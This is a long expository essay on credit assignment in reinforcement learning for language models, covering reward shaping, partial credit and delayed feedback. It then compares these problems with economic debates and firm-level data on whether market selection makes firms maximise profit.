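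Low information per token can't by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training throughout, a developer would need 10,000 times the computing power to reach any given level, but each doubling would still help as much as before. The slope becomes shallower only if efficiency keeps falling during training, which can happen when episodes get longer. If episodes lengthen in proportion to the number already run, total computing power grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing power is enough for only ten times as many episodes.

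Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI trends, calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. The figure relies on slopes estimated from a few points on company charts, and the slope depends on the training method. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability was falling five- to tenfold a year, so an expensive new ability need not stay expensive. That weakens Ord's conclusion about cost, but it doesn't make RL itself more informative.

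### Whether the gains became narrower

Ord argued that RL succeeded because it teaches a narrow range of tasks very well. An earlier generation of RL systems played Go better than any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects at once, so progress in one often came with progress in others that nobody had tested. He forecast that models would show fewer of these unplanned improvements as developers relied more on RL.

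*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, written in July 2026, agrees that RL's gains are "jagged", with large improvements on the rewarded tasks and little change, or a slight decline, on others. But it argues that pre-training generalises no further than RL, and only looks more general because predicting text involves so many different tasks. If so, developers could broaden RL's gains by rewarding more kinds of work, and Epoch AI says that much of the effort since o3 has gone into doing this.

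Models kept improving in many fields during 2026, which counts against the idea that RL would soon stop producing useful gains. It is weaker evidence about Ord's prediction that models would improve less in areas developers hadn't trained them on. A developer who trains on nearly everything leaves few such areas to check, and developers rarely publish a full list of their training tasks.

Smaller experiments can test the forecast more directly. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, then tested them on the open web. With GRPO alone, a model with 4 billion weights improved from 19% to 44% on a Chinese-language benchmark, which the researchers included to test whether the skill carried over between languages. On a harder web benchmark, it improved only from 3.3% to 5.1%. RL can therefore teach more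 than the exact tasks it scores. But the experiment tested only one skill, searching for answers, so it doesn't show that training on search would improve a model's medical advice or its prose.

### Late feedback and coarse feedback

So far the trouble has come from having one reward for many actions, not from having to wait for it. The theory of "bandits" separates these two problems. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the result of each choice. Its regret is how much worse it does in total than if it had always chosen the best option.

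Suppose the restaurant owner serves one of two soups each night, and a critic's verdict arrives 100 nights later, marked with the date of the meal. The better soup earns a good verdict five percentage points more often. For the first 100 nights she has no verdicts, so she chooses at random and serves the worse soup about 50 times. She therefore gets about 2.5 fewer good verdicts than if she had served the better soup every night. From then on, one verdict arrives every night, as it would without the delay. The delay loses her about the same number of good verdicts whether she stays open for one year or thirty.

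Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that this holds generally when the environment is stable. The regret that delay adds depends on the number of results outstanding at once, and it stays bounded if the delay does. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, reduced the added regret to roughly the number outstanding times the average gap between the options and the best one. For the two soups, that is 100 × 0.025, or the same 2.5.

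Delay increases regret much more when the results can change arbitrarily, which theorists call an adversarial environment. If diners' tastes keep shifting, a verdict on a soup from 100 nights ago may no longer apply. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running many copies of a learning method in rotation, each of which waits for its own result before choosing again. With a delay of 100 nights, the owner would need 101 copies, and over 10,000 nights each copy would learn from only about 99. If each copy's regret grows with the square root of the number of nights it handles, total regret is about ten times what it would be without the delay.

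Schlisselberg and colleagues' bound for this case grows with the square root of the total delay, summed over all rounds. Their algorithm doesn't require the kind of environment to be specified in advance. It starts by assuming stability, occasionally retries options it has rejected, and switches methods if the results look inconsistent. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extended such results to tasks with many steps. When costs change but the learner eventually sees all of them, its regret grows with the square root of the sum of the number of episodes and the total delay.

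These theorems assume that each result is labeled with the decision that produced it and measures what the learner wants. Neither assumption holds for the restaurant owner who acts on nightly sales while she waits to see whether her regulars stay. So the result for stable environments shows that delay alone need not do much harm, but it doesn't cover delay combined with coarse feedback and a proxy.

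In ordinary RL on a language model, the weights stay the same during an attempt, so almost no updates happen between an action and its score, and the feedback is more coarse than late. Delay becomes a problem when the software updates the weights before a long attempt finishes, because the results then come from an older version of the model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that training a language model on even moderately outdated results can stall or become unstable, whereas older game-playing systems learned readily from old experience.

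### When partial credit is safe

When a final score contains too little information, developers can also reward progress along the way, but this can change what the model learns. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with rewards for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it received a reward each time it approached the goal and no penalty for turning away.

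Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards, known as reward shaping, leave the best policy unchanged. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its "potential", which might be minus the distance to the goal. Then, for each move from a state s to a state s′, add:

extra reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

(If later rewards count for less, Φ(s′) needs the same discount.) The cyclist gains by approaching the goal and loses the same amount by moving away, so a full circle earns nothing. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one. If every attempt starts in the same state and every final state has a potential of zero, all attempts get the same total bonus. The bonus then can't change which policy is best, even if the potentials are badly chosen.

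Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the rewards except rescaling, including the one made for the cyclist, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Strictly safe shaping can shift credit between the steps of an attempt, but it leaves two failed attempts with the same total reward, even if one nearly succeeded and the other achieved nothing. To reward the near miss, a developer has to give up the general guarantee and rely on facts about the particular task.

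A simple rule for partial credit might list ten intermediate results from a reference solution and award a point for each one that an attempt reaches. An attempt that reaches nine but never finds the answer would score 9. An attempt that finds the answer by a shorter route might score only 3, with two points for listed results and one for the answer. Training would then favour imitating the reference solution over solving the problem.

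Fu and colleagues introduced progressive point matching, which corrects this by giving an attempt credit for any listed result it no longer needs. An attempt that reaches the answer gets credit for the whole list, so both long and short correct solutions get full marks. Fu and colleagues proved that the best policies under this reward are the same as under the final score alone, provided that some policy can reach the answer essentially every time.

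Suppose the model can choose between two approaches. A bold one finds the answer 30% of the time, earning 10 points, and otherwise earns nothing. A cautious one always reaches six of the ten results, earning 6 points, but never finds the answer. The bold approach averages 3 points, so partial credit favours the cautious one even though it never succeeds. If the bold approach could be made to work every time, it would earn 10 points and be favoured instead.

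### Experiments with finer credit

Fu and colleagues tested their method by training a model with 1.7 billion weights on generated mathematics problems with 8, 16 or 24 steps between the given facts and the answer. A second AI model judged each attempt by counting how many of the reference solution's results it reached. For the process rewards, an AI judge checked whether each part of an attempt was logically consistent. The table shows the success rate after training on 400 million tokens.

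| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final score only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Process rewards | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Scoring by segment helped a great deal on longer problems, as the theory predicts, but gave no advantage over the final score on the shortest ones. Process rewards did badly on problems of every length, probably because a step can be logical without leading towards the answer.

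The method also helped on problems that a larger model had failed in all 16 attempts, where the final score alone gave almost nothing to learn from. On ordinary competition mathematics, point matching scored slightly higher than GRPO on one competition (37.9% against 35.4%) and slightly lower on AIME (53.5% against 56.0%). Partial credit therefore seems most useful on problems that models rarely solve.

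On the hard problems, Fu and colleagues also trained one model with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt and another with 8,000, then tested both with 16,000. Oddly, the model trained with the shorter limit did better. The 8,000-token model sometimes succeeded with a quick guess, so it learned to guess early and stop. The 4,000-token model never reached an answer in training, so all its reward came from making progress. A reward can therefore encourage good or bad habits depending on how many tokens the model is allowed per attempt during training.

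A developer may know the correct answer even when no reference solution exists. Tao and colleagues use that answer to score each search or page view. After each action, they measure the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer. The action gets credit for the fraction of the remaining gap it closes, so a search that turns up nothing new gets none. Adding this credit to the usual GRPO credit raised success on a benchmark of difficult search questions from 30.0% to 35.6% for a 4-billion-weight model, and from 36.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-weight model, compared with GRPO alone.

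In tests on the smaller model, too much fine-grained credit lowered the success rate. It fell to 31.1% with the largest weight tested on action-level credit, and to 28.9%, below GRPO, when credit was spread too far back from later actions. These were single training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in both tests success rose and then fell as the setting was increased.

Du and colleagues compare failed attempts with a successful one from the same group. Their method relies on Bayes' rule:

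P(action | success) ÷ P(action) = P(success | action) ÷ P(success)

If an action is more common in successful attempts than in attempts generally, it must raise the chance of success. One method estimates this by showing a copy of the model the successful attempt and measuring whether this raises or lowers the probability the copy assigns to each segment of a failed attempt. Training then discourages each segment more or less strongly depending on the result. With a 7-billion-weight model, average success over three runs rose from 70.6% to 84.9% on simulated household tasks, and from 66.2% to 75.3% on online shopping tasks. But the method needs at least one success in the group, so in the 50-step example it can help the model learn more only from the 8% of groups that contain one.

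An older approach is to train a "critic", a model that predicts from any point in an attempt how much reward will follow. An action earns credit if the prediction rises after it. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether ordinary critics can assign credit accurately this way. They returned to the same point in a task, tried several different actions, and ran each one to the end several times to estimate which was best. The critic was least reliable for actions far from the end of the task, which are the hardest to credit, and ranked pairs of alternatives there little better than chance.

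Liu and colleagues responded by training the critic to predict eventual success as well as total reward, and by giving the success prediction less weight whenever it proved inaccurate. In most settings, this raised success rates over the RL methods they compared it with, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

Coarse and fine credit have different errors, so combining them can work better than using either alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on the household tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Credit for whole attempts gave 85.9% success, and credit for individual steps gave 84.6%. The best fixed mixture gave 93.1%. A mixture that relied more on step-level credit where the model's response was less predictable gave 96.9%, but shuffling the mixing weights among the steps reduced this to 88.5%. The 96.9% comes from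 the best of many checkpoints in a single training run, so it probably overstates the gain a little, although the final checkpoint reached 96.1%.

All these experiments used models with at most 30 billion weights, and most used tasks with a clear, checkable ending. They show that assigning credit more finely within an attempt can make RL much more efficient, but the improvement depends on having a reference solution, a known answer or some successful attempts to learn from. A developer who wants to know whether a model's business advice will look wise in five years has none of these, and has to judge progress without knowing the outcome.

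Chen and colleagues found that researchers have responded to long tasks by scoring intermediate steps in both training and testing. They warn that the two sets of scores may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If those assumptions are wrong, a model could improve on both without getting better at the task.

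## Arguments about whether markets make firms maximise profit

A restaurant that keeps losing money will close, no matter how its owner makes decisions. Economists have long argued about whether this kind of selection makes firms maximise profit. If competition removed every firm that decided badly, the survivors would behave as though they had worked out the most profitable choice each time, even if none had.

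The argument grew out of a dispute about surveys. In 1939, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, rather than by comparing the cost of one more sale with the revenue from it, as textbooks assumed. Other economists then debated whether findings like this refuted the textbook theory. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California at Los Angeles, thought both sides had missed the point. He also worked for the RAND Corporation, a military research organisation, where he tested the formulas that contractors used to predict the labour needed to build aircraft. As Levallois recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), Alchian found an average error of 25% for a run of 1,000 planes. He concluded that nobody could choose rationally between options that differed by less than the error in the forecasts.

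### Alchian's argument

Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that no one can follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain. Suppose the restaurant owner can serve office lunches, which might earn her anything from $20,000 to $40,000 a year, or cater for weddings, which might earn $150,000 or lose $50,000. The ranges overlap, so neither choice is certain to earn more, and which one she prefers will depend on how much risk she accepts. Alchian thought that choosing the higher average doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores the spread of possible profits.

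Firms in a market survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. To survive, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, but it may still fall far short of the best it could do. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

He showed that this test could work even without any intelligence. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them far-sighted. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

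Alchian's answer to the surveys was that an economist can therefore predict how an industry will respond to a change without assuming that any firm responds. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm still ends up using less labour.

Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Alchian wrote that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand. (The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is about 0.8/√N, which gives closer to 80 pairs and 8 pairs.) A firm's survival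 for 100 years is therefore no evidence of skill until one knows how many firms started and how large their risks were.

Alchian then added people's intentions back into his account. Owners who can't calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he thought this explained conventional mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets. Copying also protects an owner from blame if things go wrong. Some owners copy badly and stumble on something better, which others then copy. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

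He was less hopeful about trial and error within a single firm. It leads to the best action only if the owner can tell whether each trial succeeded and can reach the best position through a series of improvements. Without such a path, she is like a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. And if the environment keeps changing, she can't compare this year's result with last year's, so she learns only whether her firm has survived.

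### Friedman's use of it, and Winter's reply

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay on method. He argued that firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls. In Friedman's account, a firm may act from habit or by chance, but it will prosper and expand if its behaviour happens to match that of a well-informed maximiser, and otherwise it will tend to lose resources. He concluded that economists could assume maximisation, however businessmen described their decisions. Friedman put even more weight on the theory's record, saying that evidence had repeatedly failed to contradict its predictions.

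This goes further than Alchian did. In his account, selection acts only on the actions that firms actually try, and he thought an economist might be "pushing his luck too far" in expecting the result to match what perfect foresight would have chosen. If every restaurant in town overcooks its fish, the one that overcooks it least will do well. Tjalling Koopmans objected on different grounds, arguing that economists who believe in maximisation because of selection should put selection into their theories and find out what it produces.

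Alchian also hadn't explained what keeps a firm's behaviour the same from one year to the next. If every restaurant chose a new pricing rule at random each January, bankruptcy would remove those that chose badly last year, but the survivors would choose no better this year. According to Levallois, critics including Edith Penrose and, later, Sidney Winter, in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), thought this a serious weakness. Alchian told Penrose that his theory didn't depend on the biological analogy, which he had added because readers of a draft found it helpful, but any theory of selection needs something that persists, with or without the analogy.

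*An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) describes firms as relying on routines, which are established ways of doing things such as ordering stock or training cooks. Much of a routine is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully write down. Routines therefore persist, and other firms have trouble copying them exactly. When results disappoint, a firm searches for a better routine, and what it finds depends partly on chance.

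In this theory, firms adjust slowly, and an industry may be far from a settled state for a long time. Nelson and Winter therefore used simulations to follow an industry's whole path, whereas orthodox theory concentrates on the end point. They could reproduce Friedman's result in a special case where prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. They pointed out that in other cases, the most profitable rule may change as market conditions change. For example, opening a restaurant next to an office block may be very profitable only until several other restaurants do the same.

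### A market without luck

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) puts the argument into a formal model. Each firm has one owner, who can't borrow or invest elsewhere, so the firm grows only by reinvesting its own revenue. Production takes one period, doubling the inputs doubles the output, owners foresee prices perfectly, and nothing happens by chance. Some firms maximise profit with the money they have, and others follow different rules.

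Which firms survive depends on two numbers. R is the revenue a firm earns per dollar invested, and β is its owner's patience, meaning how much she values consumption next period compared with this one. To compare firm k with firm h, multiply together, for every period so far:

(β of k × R of k) ÷ (β of h × R of h)

If the product falls towards zero, firm k's share of the capital does too. So among equally patient owners, a maximiser eventually displaces any firm that keeps earning less. This supports Friedman's claim that the market eliminates poor performers.

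Markets may take a very long time to select the more profitable firms. In Blume and Easley's worked examples, owners reinvest a fraction β of their revenue, so each firm's size is multiplied every year by β times one plus its rate of return. If two equally patient owners start level and earn 5% and 4% a year, the less profitable firm will still be half the size of the other after 72 years. A less profitable firm can also outgrow a more profitable one if its owner is more patient. An owner who reinvests 98% of her revenue and earns 8% will outgrow one who reinvests 96% and earns 10%, because 0.98 × 1.08 is slightly more than 0.96 × 1.10.

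Friedman's defence also requires the market as a whole to behave as textbooks predict, but Blume and Easley found that selection can fail even when every firm maximises profit. In one example, two firms each make mostly one of two goods that customers want together, such as sausages and buns. If the sausage firm has too much capital, it makes too many sausages, their price collapses, and the firm loses most of its capital by the next period. Then there are too many buns. If customers are unwilling enough to substitute one good for the other, the market never settles. In one such case, the equations imply that the sausage firm's share of capital goes from 70% to 29%, then to 94%, then to 61%, while the efficient share is about 53%.

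In a second example, two of the four firms are efficient specialists, and the other two are inefficient but make a more even mix of the goods. When customers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, only the inefficient firms survive, probably because a mixed output suffers less from price swings. A newcomer who discovers one of the efficient methods can start with a third of all the capital and still lose it. If the two specialists merged, they would drive out the inefficient firms, but the market doesn't coordinate them while they are separate.

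Capital markets could push firms to maximise profit, since investors can move money to wherever it would earn most. This works if every investor foresees prices correctly, but then nobody ever funds an inefficient firm, so there are none for selection to remove. If investors disagree, selection acts on the investors, and an inefficient firm can survive for as long as somebody mistakenly funds it.

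Blume and Easley gave an example in which one investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, while the other always puts an eighth of his money into an inferior technology. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if she starts with more than about 99.94% of it. Her forecasts would be right if everyone shared them, but the other investor's behaviour makes them wrong.

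That result depends on the particular investment rule Blume and Easley gave her. With other rules, she wins from any starting point. Later work gives the selection argument more support. Norman, a game theorist at Oxford, summarises results by Sandroni in 2000 and by Blume and Easley in 2006. Correct beliefs eventually dominate if investors are equally patient, at least one has correct expectations, and markets are complete (so that people can trade claims on every possible future event). A firm whose investors can't insure against most of what may happen to it is far from meeting those conditions.

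### A market with luck

Dutta and Radner (1999) had already introduced chance in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, where a firm's earnings vary at random around an average. The manager decides how much risk to take, how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve. The firm fails if its capital runs out. Maximising profit means maximising the expected total of payouts, with later payouts counting for less. Returns diminish as a firm's capital grows.

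Dutta and Radner proved that a firm run this way is certain to fail eventually. Investors can't spend money that the firm keeps, and because of diminishing returns, there is a level of capital above which another dollar is worth more to them than to the firm. A maximiser pays out everything above that level, so its reserves are capped, and eventually a run of losses will be long enough to use them up. If the chance of such a run is 10% in each decade, the firm has a 35% chance of lasting a century and a 0.5% chance of lasting five centuries.

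A firm that pays out less than it earns on average has no such ceiling. Consider a restaurant with $100,000 in the bank that adds an average of $10,000 a year, with results typically varying by $50,000. By the standard formula for this kind of random process, the chance that it never runs out of money is:

1 − e^(−2 × 10,000 × 100,000 ÷ 50,000²) = 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%

Over time its reserves usually grow so large that no plausible run of losses could exhaust them.

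Such a cautious firm can still find investors if its return falls somewhat short of the maximum, unless competition for capital is so strong that only the best possible return will attract it. If new firms differ enough in their behaviour, some of these cautious ones will get started, and after a long time practically all the surviving firms will be ones that didn't maximise profit, even if new maximisers keep arriving.

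Firms that maximise profit give their investors the highest expected payout by definition, partly by accepting a greater risk of failure. The theorem shows that survival and profit are different goals, so anyone who copies the oldest firms will learn how to last, which may not be the best way to make money. The result assumes that a firm can't raise new capital when its reserves run out. Dutta and Radner say that allowing takeovers might or might not change the result much.

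Firms in the two models differ mainly in their exposure to luck. Blume and Easley conjecture that under uncertainty selection favours the rules with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, a measure that penalises large losses heavily. Suppose a firm is equally likely each year to increase its capital by 60% or to lose half of it. On average it grows by 5% a year, but one good year and one bad year leave it with 80% of its original capital (1.6 × 0.5), so it typically shrinks.

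### Whether corporations evolve

All these models ask which existing firms will survive. Selection in nature has done much more than choose among existing organisms, since it built eyes and wings out of thousands of small changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that markets can't do the same for corporations. He listed seven conditions which together give selection enough cumulative force to produce complex adaptations:

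- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between characteristics and reproduction
- characteristics that pass to distant descendants with high fidelity
- frequent births that replace a significant part of the population
- many repetitions of the process, with all of this remaining true

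Corporations vary and compete, but they rarely have offspring, and their offspring don't resemble them closely. Much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who can't be copied into a new subsidiary. The Price equation implies that selection accumulates only to the extent that traits are inherited. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate more than about four generations of change. DNA copies itself with only about one error per hundred million letters. Even so, a gene with a 3% advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread, and Yudkowsky thought corporations had been through ten generations at most.

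He accepted that bankruptcy makes competent firms more common, but compared this to how stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible. New stars don't inherit the stability of old ones, so stars never develop complicated machinery for lasting longer.

Yudkowsky finally asked where the information in a company comes from. If half of all firms go bankrupt, survival supplies one bit of information, and if only one firm in a thousand survives, it supplies about ten. A restaurant's menu, recipes, lease and staff rota involve far more decisions than ten bits could specify, and people made most of them by thinking. He concluded that humans supply designs containing hundreds or thousands of bits and that the market adds "a handful of additional bits" by rejecting some of them.

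One commenter replied that selection doesn't have to build anything complex to matter. A simple mutation that disabled the off switch in a self-replicating machine could be catastrophic. Similarly, a type of firm can spread through a market without developing any new ideas. Suppose one restaurant in a thousand belongs to a type of chain that grows by 20% a year while the rest grow by 2%. If those rates last, the chains will have half the market in about 43 years.

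Other commenters questioned whether reproduction is necessary, since companies copy each other's successful ideas, hire each other's staff and run the same software, much of which they can copy perfectly. One commenter cited Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan as the thing that evolves. Another doubted that people copy business plans accurately enough, since the same idea means different things to different managers. Commenters also disputed how often copying happens. One pointed out that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control decades after its advocates began promoting it in the 1930s, and the person who had called copying "likely" withdrew the word.

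Yudkowsky seems right that bankruptcy alone is too blunt and too rare to have produced the design of a modern company. But the replies show that market selection can still have strong effects, because a few bits can decide which of several human designs takes over an industry. How much can accumulate through copying depends on what firms copy. Companies can copy a computer program exactly, but a kitchen's way of working, which Nelson and Winter would call a routine, changes each time somebody imitates it.

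### Late profit and a single profit figure

In most of these models, profit follows soon after the decisions that produced it. A reader of *How evolution opens the black box of market competition*, a recent essay that restates Alchian's case, replied that selection works well over short periods when feedback is fast, there are few things to vary and the environment is fairly stable. Otherwise, he wrote, it may take very long or not work at all.

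When a firm takes years to make a profit, its survival until then has to depend on something else. In *Selection*, a chapter on how organisations adapt, Levinthal points out that investors have to judge projects before they are finished. A typical new product is late but making progress, and its first users are neither delighted nor hostile. Investors may abandon a project that would have succeeded or keep funding one whose early promise meant little. How well they judge depends on how strongly early performance correlates with final performance.

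The way a firm develops its product affects how well its early results predict its later performance. Levinthal describes a model he built with Hart Posen, in which some firms perfect one part of the business first, such as the technology, while others develop technology, manufacturing and marketing together. Firms that concentrate on one part improve faster at the start, so more of them pass an early screening, but their early results are less reliable predictors of how the whole business will perform. Among the survivors, the firms that developed everything together do better on average, even though they would do worse on average without screening.

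When profits arrive late, a market can therefore select directly for whatever helps a firm survive the wait, such as large reserves, patient owners and early results that impress a bank. It selects for eventual profit only to the extent that these are correlated with it. The firm will also have changed by the time the profit arrives, so a rival that copies its current methods may copy ones that did not produce the profit.

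The other difficulty is that markets reward a firm for the combined result of its decisions. A firm makes thousands of choices a year and receives one profit figure, which is extremely coarse feedback. Suppose a practice adds half a percentage point to a restaurant's profit margin, while margins typically vary by five points for other reasons. Detecting the effect with any confidence in a single year's accounts would require comparing about 800 restaurants that use the practice with 800 that don't.

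Levinthal describes the firm as a mechanism for credit assignment, since its managers have to divide credit for one result among many people and projects. They may use different measures for different decisions. Intel's managers gave factory capacity to the products with the highest profit margins, so market results shifted production towards logic chips. But they allocated research money according to their idea of Intel as a memory company, so most of it continued to go to memory.

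More detailed measures inside a firm can also mislead. The essay on market competition gives the example of a company with two departments, each choosing between two projects. Project A earns a department 20 but costs the other department 15, while project B earns 10 and costs the other nothing. If each manager is paid on her own department's results, both choose A and the company makes 10, when it would have made 20 if both had chosen B.

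The essay compares this with William Muir's experiments on hens kept nine to a cage. When Muir bred from the individual hens that laid most, he selected birds that did well by bullying their cage-mates, and after six generations they were killing each other and egg production had plummeted. When he bred from the most productive cages, production rose by 160% within a few generations. The coarser feedback gave the better result because a hen's own egg count didn't include how much she reduced her cage-mates' laying. A company's total profit likewise includes the harm its departments do to each other, though the owner can't tell from it which department is responsible.

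## What data on firms show about the strength of market selection

If markets select for efficiency, productive firms should grow and unproductive ones should shrink or close. Firms differ enough in productivity for such selection to have a large effect. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* that a British manufacturer one standard deviation above its industry's average produces more than three times as much value per worker as one that is one standard deviation below. Yet these differences seem to have only a modest effect on which firms grow.

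### Improvement within firms and movement between them

An industry becomes more productive if its firms improve or if its better firms take over more of the work. Suppose two bakeries each employ half of a town's bakers. A baker adds $100,000 of value a year at the first and $60,000 at the second, so the average is $80,000. A year later, a baker at either bakery adds $2,000 more, and the first bakery employs 52% of the bakers. The average is now $82,800. Of the $2,800 increase, $2,000 comes from improvement within the bakeries and $800 from bakers moving to the more productive one.

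For a whole industry, write s for a firm's share of the workers and π for its productivity. A bar means the average over the two years:

change in industry productivity = Σ (s̄ × change in π) + Σ (π̄ × change in s)

The first sum is the within-firm part and the second is the between-firm part. This decomposition is closely related to the Price equation. The between-firm part corresponds to the equation's covariance term, since it is positive when the more productive firms gain share. The within-firm part corresponds to the equation's second term, except that here the change comes from firms altering their own methods, not from errors in copying.

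Dosi and colleagues applied the formula to 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries, mostly from 2000 to 2007. All the firms had at least 20 employees, and the American ones were listed on a stock exchange. In the median industry, the between-firm part made up 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and −1% in Germany. The negative figure means jobs moved slightly towards less productive firms.

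The figures do not show stronger selection in the US and the UK, even though markets there are less regulated. No industry stood out consistently across countries. In textiles, for example, the between-firm part was 57% in France and negative in the other three countries.

These percentages are only a rough guide to the strength of selection. They are shares of a total, so the same movement of workers accounts for a smaller percentage in an industry where every firm is improving fast. They also depend on how a firm's share of its industry is measured. An efficient bakery may win customers without hiring anyone, in which case its sales would grow but its number of jobs would not.

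In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues applied both measures to Italian and French manufacturers between 1989 and 2004. Their version of the formula has a third part, the interaction, which is positive when the firms that improve also gain share. The table shows each part as a percentage of productivity growth, averaged over industries and years.

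| Country and measure of share | Within | Between | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, employment | 104% | 41% | −45% |
| Italy, sales | 153% | −30% | −23% |
| France, employment | 121% | 63% | −85% |
| France, sales | 89% | 12% | −1% |

The between-firm part in Italy is positive by one measure and negative by the other. The large negative interactions for employment probably reflect firms that raised productivity by cutting staff. Dosi and colleagues' formula splits the interaction equally between the other two parts, which would make the between-firm part for employment about 19% in Italy and 21% in France. The within-firm part is the largest in every row, and earlier research on Canada also found that movement between existing plants contributed little to productivity growth after 1979. But the results vary too much between measures to put much weight on any single percentage.

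### Whether productive firms grow faster

A more direct test is to compare each firm's growth with its productivity. Many models of competition assume that a firm's share changes according to a rule like this one, known as replicator dynamics:

change in share = constant × share × (productivity − industry average)

Under this rule, a firm that stays above average keeps gaining share, and its advantage compounds.

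Dosi and colleagues related each firm's sales growth to its productivity in the same year and the year before, compared with other firms in its industry. In the median industry, productivity accounted for 19% of the variance in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the US and 14% in the UK. Other lasting differences between firms, which the researchers couldn't identify, accounted for more of the variance.

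A share of 16% corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, which is not negligible. But nearly all of that share came from changes in productivity rather than its level. Being 10% more productive this year went with about two percentage points more growth, while having been 10% more productive last year went with about two points less. The two effects cancel out for a firm that was 10% above average in both years, so it grew no faster than its competitors.

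This is a problem for the argument that competition eventually leaves only the most efficient firms, which depends on firms with a lasting advantage continuing to grow. If a firm gains market share only in the year it improves, a badly run competitor can stay in business indefinitely at a smaller size.

Even the effect of changes in productivity may not all be selection. If a bakery fills a large order with its existing staff, its sales and output per worker both jump that year, although no customer chose it for its efficiency. Dosi and colleagues checked whether growth in one year predicted productivity in later years, and concluded that any bias from growth affecting productivity would make selection look stronger than it is. Their check doesn't cover effects within the same year, like the bakery's, which would also make selection look stronger than it is.

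Dosi and colleagues did not find a stronger effect of productivity on firms' growth when they averaged the figures over periods of about four years. Productivity accounted for roughly 10% of the variance in growth in France and the UK and 15% in Germany and the US. Markets may need longer to reward efficiency, since four years is short compared with the decades that some theoretical models require.

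Bottazzi and colleagues had reported a much weaker relationship, with productivity typically accounting for less than 5% of the variance in growth. They seem to have got this figure by multiplying two fractions, although the first, by their own formula, is already productivity's share of the total variance. That share averages about 12% in both countries, so the two studies agree more closely than their summaries suggest.

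### Where the link between efficiency and growth breaks

In the models of Nelson and Winter and of Blume and Easley, efficient firms earn more, reinvest their profits and so outgrow other firms. Bottazzi and colleagues tested separately whether efficient firms earn more and whether profitable firms grow faster. Efficient firms did earn more, and productivity accounted for about 35% of the variance in profit margins in Italy and 42% in France. But profit margins accounted for only about 10% of the variance in growth in Italy and 7% in France.

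So the weak link is between profit and growth. A restaurant owner with a good margin may use the profit to pay off her mortgage rather than open a second restaurant. Selection by reinvestment works only if successful owners want to expand and can manage a larger business.

These samples consist mostly of established firms, and selection may have removed the worst ones before the studies began. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, avoided this problem by using a survey that followed American businesses from their founding in 2004 until 2011. Among 863 of these firms, productivity accounted for 19–21% of the variance in growth, again almost entirely through changes in productivity. Profitability accounted for only 1.4%.

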